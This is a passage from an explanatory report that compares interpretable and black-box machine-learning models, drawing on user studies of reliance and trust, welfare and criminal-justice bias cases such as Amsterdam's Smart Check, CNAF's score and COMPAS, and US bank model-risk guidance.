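| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

With emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of support than alone, and the three did not differ significantly. With birds, only the two groups with concepts did significantly better than people working alone. Those two groups did not differ significantly from the label-only group, so the result does not show that concepts help more than a label alone.

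The items the model got wrong are a better test of appropriate reliance. Each item had only two possible answers, so anyone who got one of these right must have disagreed with the model. With emails, people who saw only the label got 55 percent of these items right, and people who also saw the concepts got 68 percent. The overall scores imply that both groups were right on about 87 percent of the items the model got right. The concepts therefore helped people reject bad advice without making them reject more good advice, as a readable model should, but the result is only just significant (p = 0.047).

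The results for birds were different. On photographs the model classified correctly, people's accuracy rose from 74 percent without support to 85 percent with the label and about 90 percent with concepts. On photographs it misclassified, people with editable concepts were right 60 percent of the time. The overall scores imply about 70 percent for people working alone, 55 percent for people with the label and 50 percent for people with concepts they could not edit. These differences were not significant, and each person saw only two misclassified birds, but the results suggest that people gained from the concepts mainly by following the model more.

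About a third of the people who could edit the concepts never did, 31 of 87 with emails and 30 of 86 with birds. The others mostly used the feature as intended. With birds, they changed 33 percent of the concepts the model got wrong and 5 percent of those it got right. With emails, where concepts such as time pressure are harder to judge, the figures were 22 and 9 percent. Editing made no difference to accuracy on emails, but on birds people were right 88 percent of the time when they changed something and 79 percent when they did not.

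After Bogani and colleagues excluded people who never edited anything, the group with editable concepts scored 86 percent on birds, significantly more than the label-only group's 79 percent. This is no longer a fair comparison, because they removed the least active people from one group and could not do the same in the other. They argue that self-selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the same exclusion made no difference to the email results. But effort may matter more with unfamiliar sparrows than with emails.

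Overall trust scores did not differ significantly between the groups in either study, but one item did. People who edited concepts agreed less than the label-only group that the system could do the task better than a novice, with medians for birds of 4 and 5 respectively. The people who edited concepts had seen the model make mistakes about things they could check for themselves. With birds, they got the best results but rated the model somewhat lower on this item, so a company that judged the display by a trust survey would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

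Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help when people find the task hard, can easily see whether a concept is present, and take the trouble to edit. The first two conditions are difficult to separate because the bird task was both less familiar and based on clearer concepts. To find out which matters more, researchers would need a hard task with vague concepts or an easy one with clear concepts.

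### Eight sleep specialists

Professionals may behave differently from members of the public judging sparrows. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), eight professional sleep scorers checked recordings for arousals, the brief disruptions of sleep that help doctors diagnose conditions such as sleep apnea. A neural network suggested where the arousals began, either from the start or after the expert had scored the recording by hand. In what the researchers call the white-box condition, experts also saw the network's confidence and charts of the signals that had influenced it. The network was the same with or without these additions, so the study compares a black-box model with and without post-hoc explanations.

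On a ten-point scale, the experts rated their trust in the network at 7.3 without explanations and 8.8 with them, compared with 8.4 for confidence in their own manual scoring. All eight said the explanations helped them check the network's suggestions.

The effect on accuracy is much less clear. Kraft and colleagues report that explanations improved performance by about 30 percent when experts used the network to check their own work. They measured performance by dividing the experts' F1 score by the network's F1 score on the same recording. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if someone finds most of the real arousals and marks few false ones.

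| When help came | Explanations | Network alone (F1) | Experts with network (F1) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After manual scoring | No | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| After manual scoring | Yes | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| From the start | No | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| From the start | Yes | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.84 |

The 30 percent is the difference between ratios of 0.69 and 0.90. Much of it arises because the network itself scored lower on the recording used with explanations. The experts' F1 rose by only 13 percent, from 0.52 to 0.59. When help came from the start, their F1 was lower with explanations than without. Each row also comes from a different patient, so nobody can tell how much of any difference is due to the explanations rather than the recording.

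The scores in the table compare the experts with the hospital's original annotations, which the researchers also used to train the network. By this measure, help from the network after manual scoring raised the experts' F1 from 0.42 to 0.56. Measured against a consensus of human scorers, their average F1 was 0.57 both before and after. With help, the experts found 84 percent of the arousals in the consensus, up from 69, but only 44 percent of their marks were correct, down from 51. These averages combine the sessions with and without explanations. Kraft and colleagues conclude that the experts could not reliably tell the network's good suggestions from its bad ones. However, the consensus is a weak standard, because the scorers agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance would produce.

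Sessions with explanations also lasted about twice as long. For checking finished work, the median was 66 minutes with explanations and 38 without, but one participant said that the evaluation went much faster with them. Another accepted nearly all of the network's suggestions and thought it had marked 95 percent of arousals correctly. By the consensus standard, this expert had 75 correct marks and 236 false ones after checking with the network, the lowest precision of the eight experts.

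### Telling people where a model fails

If explanations can raise trust without improving decisions, it may work better to tell people directly about a model's weaknesses. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tried this with 418 people in Britain, who judged a neural network's predictions about skin cancer. Each person saw 15 cases, with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a heat map for each. Before they began, one group saw no examples of the network's output, a second saw examples in which it was confident, a third saw examples in which it was unconfident, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the network's answer a great deal.

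Compared with showing no examples, only the information about rotation and blurring made a reliable difference, and only to ratings of individual cases. The researchers compared people's ratings with six measures of the network's actual performance, including its overall accuracy and its accuracy on the cases that person had seen. For trust in individual predictions, the difference was significant on three of the six. The researchers found no effect on a general questionnaire about trust in the system after adjusting for how trusting people were beforehand. The same information could equally be disclosed about an interpretable model, so this result concerns the effect of disclosure rather than the type of model.

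The set of cases people saw, one of five, explained about 31 percent of the variation in how far their trust ratings were from the network's real performance, while the introduction explained about 3 percent. Some of the sets' effect is arithmetic, because this gap depends on the network's performance as well as the person's rating. If a network is right on 70 percent of one set and 90 percent of another, a person who rates every case at 70 will look perfectly calibrated on the first and badly calibrated on the second. The sets explained only about 6 percent of the variation in the ratings themselves.

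Ventura and colleagues also found no sign that people became better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is not surprising because participants never learned which predictions were right. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* describes an experiment that did give people feedback on outcomes, and this feedback had a larger and more reliable effect on trust than interpretability did. A hospital could give its staff such feedback about any model, as long as it records what later happened to patients.

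The skin-cancer study measured stated trust rather than reliance, because participants did not have to make a decision. They also gave nearly the same answers when asked how much they trusted a prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate it was. Researchers who want to distinguish these ideas will probably have to observe what people do.

### Do people understand readable models better?

Some studies have compared an interpretable model with a real black box, but they tested whether people understood the models, which is only one step towards relying on them appropriately. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) recruited 168 people who worked in education to use models that predict which students will fail, and 168 who worked in real estate to use models that predict which houses will sell for more than $645,000. Each person saw one interpretable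 model (a decision tree or a linear formula) and one black-box model (with or without SHAP). For each model, they predicted the output for one case and named the most important input.

The two classes of model did not differ significantly on either task. People rated the interpretable models as more confusing. Many people who saw a diagram of a decision tree assumed that the question at the top or one at the bottom must be the most important, even though the instructions identified which inputs mattered most. Bell and colleagues conclude that people can understand what a black-box model does without knowing how it works.

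The study's design weakens this result. Each person answered only one question of each type per model. The question about the most important input was confusing, because it asked about the model as a whole but came with the details of a single student or house. Everyone, including people with a bare black box, had already seen a general ranking of the inputs. The study shows that drawing the tree or printing the formula added little to that ranking, at least for people who spent about ten minutes on the whole survey.

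John-Mathews got a more favourable result for the loan scorecard, whose users were the best at saying how to change a refused application. He also asked people to predict the effect of changes they had not seen explained, such as having more loans approved in the past. The scorecard group got an average of 1.22 out of two questions right, compared with 0.78 for people with no explanation and 0.80 for people with a chart of Shapley values. People who had read two statements about what would have reversed the decision averaged only 0.56, yet they rated their ability to predict the algorithm at 4.36 on a seven-point scale, higher than the 3.93 of people with no explanation.

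The scorecard is also less work to use than the linear formulas that Bell and colleagues tested, which required users to calculate a sum and compare it with a threshold.

*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) describes a field experiment on how employees at a large multinational fashion company used algorithmic recommendations. According to MIT Sloan, the business school where some of the research took place, employees accepted fewer recommendations when they could see how the model worked. One possible reason is that seeing inside an algorithm makes people overconfident in their understanding of it, so they overrule it when they should not. Employees accepted more recommendations when respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the algorithm, and colleagues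 can do this with any kind of model.

### Why some displays helped

The displays that helped may have done so because they gave people something to check. People can check "striped chest" by looking at the bird in the photograph. A coefficient of $350,000 per bathroom is the same for every apartment, so it doesn't help people spot an apartment the model will overprice. A chart showing that a patient's pulse influenced the network doesn't show a sleep scorer whether an arousal took place. This would also explain why people edited concepts more accurately with birds than with emails. It remains a guess, because no experiment has compared these displays on the same task.

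People also need information that the model lacks. A user who looks only at the model's inputs and reasoning can repeat its calculation but has little basis for overruling it. Asking people for their own answer first, or warning them about an unusual case, directs their attention to the case itself. Neither method requires an interpretable model.

The experiments on prices, concepts and sleep each used one model, or two nearly identical ones, and changed what users saw. They therefore measured the effect of showing people more, not the effect of choosing an interpretable model. A bank with an interpretable model can show loan officers just a short warning and keep the full formula for the people who check the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues similarly suggest hiding a model's workings until a user asks to see them.

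None of these studies compared all three options (a black box alone, a black box with explanations and an interpretable model) by counting how often professionals followed each one when it was right and when it was wrong. A hospital can collect similar evidence about its own staff by recording each doctor's answer before and after the prediction appears, and later adding the outcome. With enough cases, it can fill in all four cells of the table for each model it is considering.

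## Is bias easier to detect in an interpretable model?

A loan officer who sees one application at a time cannot tell whether a model treats two groups of applicants differently, because the pattern appears only across many cases. Finding it requires either the model itself or a large set of its decisions. Reading the model can show whether it uses a protected trait, such as sex or nationality, or an obvious proxy for one, but only an outcome test can show whether its mistakes fall more heavily on one group. Rudin argues that people can detect and debate possible bias much more easily in an interpretable model than in a black box. She is probably right about bias in the inputs a model uses, but the best-known cases have mostly involved unequal errors between groups.

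### Traits and proxies

A model's list of inputs shows whether it uses sex directly, even to someone who doesn't understand its formula. The owner of a black-box model can publish that list too. A behavioural test like the one described for asthma can then show how much sex affects the model's predictions.

Proxies are harder to find. A person's housing or postcode may carry information about nationality, and several weak proxies together may carry a lot. Reading a model does not show which inputs are proxies, because their link to nationality depends on the population. But with data on the groups, an auditor can divide the difference in their average scores exactly among the inputs of an additive model.

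Suppose a benefits model adds 0.8 to the score of anyone who shares an address and subtracts 0.3 from the score of anyone with savings. Among foreign applicants, 40 percent share an address and 20 percent have savings. Among citizens, the figures are 15 and 50 percent. The average score of foreign applicants is then higher by

0.8 × (0.40 − 0.15) − 0.3 × (0.20 − 0.50) = 0.20 + 0.09 = 0.29

and sharing an address accounts for about two-thirds of the difference. An auditor can average SHAP values over each group to get a similar breakdown for a black-box model, but the shares may change with the baseline she chooses.

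This advantage comes from the additive form, which explains a gap in scores between two groups but doesn't show how often the model is wrong about either.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

The city of Amsterdam chose an interpretable model and worked hard to make it fair. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked for documents about the model in January 2023, and the city complied at once. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes what the newsroom found.

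The model, called Smart Check, was an EBM that estimated whether an application for welfare was worth investigating. It had 15 inputs, none of which was a protected trait. It used information about applicants' addresses, housing, income, assets and earlier benefits, according to *Researchworthiness*, the City of Amsterdam's entry for the model in the Dutch register of public algorithms. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon people to meetings and visit their homes. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of investigations.

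The training data came from past investigations. More than half of these cases were labeled "investigation worthy", although the city's ordinary process flagged only about 7 percent of the beneficiary population. The city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had been too quick to suspect foreigners, the model could have learned the same bias.

The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and human experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30 percent more often than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The designers had known that some inputs might act as proxies, but they needed this test to learn how much that mattered. The caseworkers' process had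 different biases. They wrongly investigated women more often than men and, apparently, non-Dutch applicants less often than Dutch ones.

### Several ways to count the same mistakes

Lighthouse Reports published several error measures for the original model, and together they determine what happened to every 1,000 applicants in each group.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
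| Flagged, worth investigating | 353 | 209 |
| Flagged, not worth investigating | 177 | 137 |
| Not flagged, worth investigating | 244 | 261 |
| Not flagged, not worth investigating | 226 | 393 |

The measures all use these counts but divide them differently.

| Measure | Calculation | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Flagged / all applicants | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged / all applicants | 17.68% | 13.70% |
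| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged / all not worth investigating | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged / all flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The model wrongly flagged 44 percent of non-Dutch applicants whose applications were in order (177 out of 403), compared with 26 percent of Dutch applicants whose applications were in order (137 out of 530), so by this measure it was unfair to non-Dutch people. But among the people it flagged, 40 percent of the Dutch had applications that were in order (137 out of 346), compared with 33 percent of the non-Dutch (177 out of 530), which made it unfair to the Dutch by that measure.

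Both can be true because the groups had different base rates. By the officials' judgement, about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applications in these figures were worth investigating, and 47 percent of the Dutch ones. The measures are connected by a formula:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [FDR / (1 − FDR)] × TPR

FPR is the false positive rate, p is the share of the group worth investigating, FDR is the false discovery rate, and TPR is the true positive rate, the share of cases worth investigating that the model finds. The FPR is 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59 = 0.44 for non-Dutch applicants and 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44 = 0.26 for Dutch applicants.

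If the city had improved the model until its FDR and TPR for Dutch applicants matched those for non-Dutch applicants, the false positive rate for Dutch applicants would still have been 0.89 × 0.50 × 0.59 = 0.26, and the gap would have been as wide as before. As long as p differs between the groups, no model that makes both false positives and false negatives can equalise all three measures, whether or not it is interpretable.

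The formula rules out closing every gap at once, but some gaps can be narrowed together. Flagging fewer non-Dutch applicants, for instance, would narrow both the gap in the share flagged and the gap in the false positive rate. Lighthouse Reports compares the problem to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another, but the formula does not prove this.

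The values of p may also be wrong, because they depend on officials' judgements, and any bias in the recorded outcomes carries over into an outcome test. If officials were too quick to call non-Dutch applications suspicious, some of the 353 "correct" flags were mistakes, and the model was harsher on non-Dutch people than the table suggests.

The city chose the false positive share as its measure. It reasoned that needless investigations harm people, so each group should bear the same burden of them. It rejected the false discovery rate because it considered that measure too narrowly tied to the efficiency of the model's predictions.

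### Reweighting and the live pilot

To reduce the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among the cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to the others. Among the remaining cases it did the opposite.

Suppose 60 out of 100 past non-Western cases are labelled "investigation worthy", and 40 out of 100 Western ones. If each of those 60 non-Western cases counts as 50/60 of a case and each of the other 40 as 50/40, positive cases make up exactly half of the group's total weight. The same is true of the Western group if its 40 positive cases each count as 50/40 and the other 60 as 50/60. An input that only carries information about nationality then no longer helps to predict the label. Developers can reweight the training data for a random forest or a neural network in the same way, so this repair did not depend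 on having an EBM.

It worked on the city's chosen measure, making the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal. But the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap grew too.

In the summer of 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. (The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, and from April to July according to the register.) The bias reversed, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more often than men. The number of investigations mostly went up, and they were hardly more likely to find a problem than under the old process. In late November 2023 the city announced it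 would shelve the project.

The threshold was probably too low, since suspicious cases were far more common in the training data than among real applicants. Raising it would have reduced flags, but a low threshold does not explain why the bias changed direction. The people who applied in 2023 may have differed from earlier applicants, the reweighting may have gone too far, or some of the change may have been chance over a short pilot. Reading the model could not have shown why the bias changed, because its curves stayed the same and only the applicants and recorded outcomes were new.

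Outsiders could check the model because the city was open about it. European privacy law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so it ran the newsroom's tests itself and returned totals for eight demographic groupings, three datasets and the model before and after reweighting. Its reruns did not exactly match its own earlier results. The city could have run these tests and shared the totals for a black-box model too. The City of Amsterdam register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use, but still includes the assurance that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

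### The French family-benefits score

A French case gives more support to Rudin's view. CNAF, the national family-benefits fund, pays 13.8 million households and scores each one every month for the risk of overpayment. Inspectors work from a list with the highest scores first. The digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net fought for months to get the source code. It first received a copy with almost all the variable names blacked out, and eventually obtained two old versions, used from 2010 to 2014 and from 2014 to 2018, with a few names still hidden.

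The group published its analysis, *Scoring of welfare beneficiaries*, in November 2023. The formula was simple. According to a document from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, the program adds up weights between −0.81 and +0.89 and converts the total to a score from 0 to 1. Critics could see that, among about forty parameters, low income, unemployment and the minimum income benefit all raised the score. Receiving a disability benefit while working also raised it, and had one of the strongest effects. A local director had argued that the algorithm was neutral because nobody could explain why it targeted a particular file, but anyone who had the weights could explain this.

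The group also found a proxy for single mothers, whom none of the variables it could see identified directly. The formula used the total number of months that the heads of the household had worked in the past year, which can reach 24 for a couple but only 12 for a lone parent. To estimate the combined effect of this and other variables, the group invented five typical households and calculated their scores. It had to assume values for some thirty variables, so it presented the results only as an indication.

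La Quadrature du Net itself doubts that the formula matters much. Overpayments mostly come from honest mistakes, which are most common among people on benefits with complicated rules. Any accurate model of overpayments will therefore target poor people, whichever variables it uses, and CNAF could replace a controversial variable with an acceptable one that has the same effect. If that is right, debating individual weights may distract from the decision to target overpayments at all.

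### CNAF's new model

In January 2026 CNAF began using a new model and put its source code online for the first time. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) explains that CNAF chose logistic regression so that people could understand the model. CNAF excluded sex and address because no benefit rule depends on them in a way that would justify their use. It excluded nationality even though some rules depend on it, and dropped records of earlier inspections and of how often people log in to its website. Its training data were better than Amsterdam's because they came from 12,000 randomly selected files that inspectors had checked. The model predicts overpayments of at least €600 that have lasted at least six months, which inspectors found in 18 percent of these files.

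The note gives an odds ratio for every category of every variable, so a reader can compare households by multiplying the ratios. The ratios in this example come from the part of the model that covers the period before a recent reform. A household on a low wage might receive more than €250 a month in in-work benefit (2.7) and between €200 and €1,400 in total benefits (1.5), file quarterly income declarations (1.9), and earn a little less than the minimum wage (1.1). The product is about 8.5. For a couple who both work (0.8), earn at least twice the minimum wage (0.5) and receive little from CNAF, the product is 0.4. If the two households are alike in everything else, the first household's modelled odds of a large overpayment are about 21 times the second's.

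The 1.9 in this example comes from a variable with a misleading name. CNAF lists it under maintenance payments, yet households get the same 1.9 whether they declared receiving maintenance or declared receiving none. Only households that never made a declaration get 1.0. The variable therefore seems to identify people who have to file quarterly declarations, which certain income-tested benefits require. La Quadrature du Net warned in 2023 that CNAF could use these declarations to identify the same people without naming their benefits. A reader can find this proxy just by looking at the table, though there is no reason to suspect concealment, because the new model still openly includes the minimum income benefit.

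Reading the model was much less useful for judging whether it was biased against lone parents. A working group of CNAF's ethics committee examined this question in November 2025, and the minutes, *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (CNAF, 2025), conclude that the variable for the adults' work did not discriminate directly. The variable puts 98 percent of lone-parent families in the reference category, which has an odds ratio of exactly 1. But when CNAF counted who had the highest scores, lone parents made up 49 percent of the top 1 percent under the 2018 model and, depending on the version, 40 to 43 percent of the top 5 percent.

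Inspectors found long-lasting overpayments in 31 percent of lone parents' files, compared with 18 percent of all files, and lone parents account for 27 percent of all such cases. These figures imply that they are about 16 percent of recipients. They would therefore make up about 16 percent of files checked at random and 27 percent of files checked in proportion to overpayments, but they make up almost half of the files at the top of the ranking. The committee noted that this share falls further down the list. The effect on lone parents therefore depends on how many files CNAF decides to check, a number that does not appear in the formula's weights.

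These are shares of high scores, so they do not show how many lone parents were flagged wrongly. CNAF also points out that households with no income would face more checks under random selection than under its score, because they have less to get wrong in a declaration. Still, the counts showed a disparity that the published odds ratios did not. CNAF could easily read the model it had used for years, but it confirmed to Lighthouse Reports during an earlier investigation that it had never audited the model for bias. It now plans to monitor which groups inspectors check, including by nationality, so it will need to keep data on a trait it removed from the model.

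Fifteen organisations challenged the score before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024. Ten more joined in January 2026, and the plaintiffs expected a public hearing that spring, according to the European Network Against Racism's statement *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (ENAR, 2026). The publication did not include the version in use until January 2026, which La Quadrature du Net (2026) formally requested on 28 January.

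### What ProPublica showed about COMPAS

Journalists at the news organisation ProPublica could not see how COMPAS calculated its risk scores, so they checked for bias by analysing the scores themselves. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their later arrests. They also fitted a regression to the scores and found that, after adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and later arrests, black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score.

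As noted earlier, Rudin objects that this regression was not COMPAS. The real formula seems to be nonlinear, and a linear regression can then find an effect of race where there is none. Suppose a score is simply the square of the number of earlier arrests. In group A, half the people have no arrests and half have two, so their scores are 0 and 4. In group B everyone has one arrest and a score of 1. An analyst who fits a linear formula with group as an input gets

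score = 2 × arrests − 1, plus 1 for members of group A

The regression reproduces every score perfectly but includes a penalty for group A that the real formula does not have. An analyst who could read the real formula would not have needed the regression. Secrecy, rather than complexity, probably caused the confusion in this case.

ProPublica's error rates do not depend on the regression. Among people who were not rearrested within two years, 44.9 percent of black and 23.5 percent of white defendants had a medium or high score. Among those who were rearrested, 28.0 percent of black and 47.7 percent of white defendants had a low score. The company that sold COMPAS replied that a medium or high score meant roughly the same for both groups, since the false discovery rate, the share of people with such a score who were not rearrested, was 37 percent for black defendants and 41 percent for white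 ones. The pattern is almost the same as in Amsterdam, and the base rates again differed, with 51 percent of black and 39 percent of white defendants rearrested.

The error rates show that black defendants who were not arrested again were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been given a risk label that could count against them. They do not show that COMPAS used race, or that another formula would have avoided the problem. The rates also depend on arrests, which reflect where the police look as well as who commits crimes. Anyone can see that the short CORELS rule list for the same county does not use race, but they would still have to count its mistakes to find out whether it makes them equally often for black and white defendants.

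### A health score that predicted the wrong thing

A study of a commercial health score shows how much researchers can learn without seeing a formula. American hospitals used the score, which did not include race as an input, to choose patients for an extra-care programme. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the scores and medical records of about 6,000 black and 43,500 white patients at one large hospital.

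The researchers compared the health of black and white patients who had the same score. At the score where patients entered the programme automatically, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so black patients had to be sicker to get the same help. They calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of black patients above that score from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

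The bias arose because the score's target was the cost of a patient's care. Care for black patients with the same number of conditions cost about $1,800 a year less, partly because they had less access to it. The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an outcome test based on cost would have shown little wrong. The researchers saw the bias only when they compared scores with health.

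An EBM trained to predict costs would probably have had the same bias, and its curves would have looked sensible, with higher predicted costs for patients who had more diagnoses and higher past bills. The useful information was that the score predicted costs, and an owner can state the target of any kind of model in one line. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the target to a combination of health and costs, the disparity fell by 84 percent.

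### Do people notice an unfair model?

So far the people looking for bias have been journalists, campaigners and researchers who had months to work on it. Two experiments tested whether members of the public notice bias in a few minutes.

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, showed 818 people a biased model that recommended whether to grant loans. Most participants had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The model used boosted trees trained on census data, with five inputs including sex. In a test set it approved 24 percent of men and 1.4 percent of women. Each participant saw seven applications with an explanation of each recommendation, including applications from a man and a woman who were identical except for sex but got different recommendations. The explanation display varied by group, and the displays included LIME and SHAP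 charts.

People who understood the model better trusted it less, although the correlation was weak (−0.28). Perceived bias seems to account for the link. Each extra point on the comprehension test was associated with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each extra point of perceived bias was associated with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Once the researchers controlled for perceived bias, comprehension had no significant effect on trust.

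They then ran three controlled comparisons, and measured the effects in standard deviations.

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explicit numbers to a chart | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Making the display more complicated, same biased model | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

Lower trust is the right response to a model that rejects almost all women, so the clearer chart helped. The result in the last row is more worrying, because a designer could make the same unfair model look fairer just by adding material to the screen. People also trusted the model much more when they expected it to give them a loan, or agreed that it should refuse them one.

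The study tested a kind of bias that is easy to detect. Sex was one of five named inputs, and after every application the researchers asked participants whether the model included discriminatory factors. Some participants called even the fairer model discriminatory because sex and age appeared on the screen. A model that penalised women through a proxy would have been harder to catch. The model was also a black box with post-hoc explanations, so the results are about how clearly a display presents information, not about choosing an interpretable model.

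The other experiment, in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026), used a model with a single rule, which predicts that black men will fail the American bar exam and everyone else will pass. Because most candidates pass, the rule is 93.7 percent accurate, slightly below the 94.8 percent accuracy of predicting that everyone passes.

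The 83 participants judged eight candidates with the help of this "AI system", without ever seeing its rule. One group got the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had built the system. A second group also got accuracy statistics. A third got all of this plus charts of the candidate's grades and test scores, and the real exam results of three similar people. All of this information was true, but none of it revealed what the model based its predictions on.

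The third group agreed with the model 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent for the others, and followed it more often when it was wrong. Its average trust rating was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for the group with the least information. On a seven-point scale, people with the least information rated the model's fairness across race at 3.9, and the other two groups rated it at 4.8. The groups' ratings did not differ significantly on gender, overall bias or ethics, though with fewer than 30 people per group the study could have missed a difference. In written comments, 12 of the 28 people with the least information raised a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups, but nobody in any group worked out the rule.

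The two experiments added different kinds of information, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether more information helps. The numbers Kaufman and colleagues added to the chart showed how much sex affected the recommendation, while the extra charts in the bar-exam study drew attention to grades that the model ignored. Correll and colleagues did not show any group the rule itself, so they did not measure how much reading it would have helped. Few people who read it would probably have missed the bias. A table of predicted pass rates would have exposed the bias just as well, because it would have shown 0 percent for black men and 100 percent for everyone else.

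## What do laws and supervisors require of each kind of model?

Amsterdam and CNAF both chose interpretable models, though no law required them to. The main rules on lenders' models in the United States, the European Union and Canada also leave the type of model to the lender, but they require certain information and test results. Most regulations do not specify how to measure explainability, according to *Transparent AI* (2025). The rules still affect the choice of model, because a lender can copy some of the required information straight from a scorecard but needs extra work to get it from a boosted ensemble.

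### How American supervisors treat complexity

For fifteen years American banks managed their models under guidance called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) states that a model's inherent risk increases with its complexity, and that the rigor of testing should match. A boosted ensemble therefore has a higher inherent risk than a scorecard.

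A model's total risk depends on its inherent risk, what the bank uses it for and how much money is at stake. A scorecard used to decide every mortgage application at a large bank could need closer checks than a boosted ensemble used to decide who gets a brochure.

The agencies also expect somebody independent to check that a model's design is sound. For some models, this means examining the underlying theory. For others, the agencies say "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. A bank can therefore use a model that nobody can interpret directly, as long as it can examine the model with post-hoc methods or compare it with others. The guidance does not list acceptable interpretability measures or set a standard for how faithful they must be. Krishna and colleagues found that explanation methods often disagree, so a bank could pick the one that makes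 its model look most sensible.

The bank with the scorecard would give its reviewers the card, the reasons for its inputs and bands, and a comparison of predicted and actual defaults. The bank with the boosted ensemble would provide the same comparison, along with the training settings, the results of its interpretability measures and probably a simpler model as a benchmark. Both would have to state the model's purpose and limits and keep monitoring it. These expectations still apply if a vendor withholds the code, and the bank still has to understand the design and test the results.

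Some scorecards are outside the guidance. The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories, and they exclude simple arithmetic and rule-based processes with no such theory behind them. A scorecard probably counts as a model if a statistician fitted its points to past loans, but it may not if a loan officer made up the same points from experience, even though both cards would refuse the same people.

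SR 26-2 also has limited force. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they say failing to follow it will not in itself draw supervisory criticism. They can still act on violations of law, or on unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. According to the law firm Davis Polk, examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it were law, so this is a deliberate change. In its bulletin on the new guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models and announced that the agencies would soon ask for information on how banks use AI.

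The April guidance does not cover generative models, which produce text or images, or agentic models, which take actions themselves. On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a separate framework for these, announced in Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the American government's new name for all AI. The framework is a resource for examiners and sets no expectations for banks, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Scorecards and boosted ensembles mostly remain under the April guidance.

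The OCC's framework (2026) gives technical sophistication less weight than SR 26-2 gives complexity. Banks may rank uses by their consequences, how much authority they hand over, and how closely people supervise them. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists several factors in the ranking, including explainability and whether the bank can reverse a decision. The OCC also warns that opacity can make it harder to explain an outcome or notice a breach of the law, though the bank's legal duties stay the same.

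### What a refused applicant must be told

For lenders, the most important of those duties comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974. According to the official commentary reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1002*, Regulation B, which implements the Act, applies to every method of judging credit, whether by a person or a scoring system. Once an application is complete, the lender has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it must give the applicant the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them.

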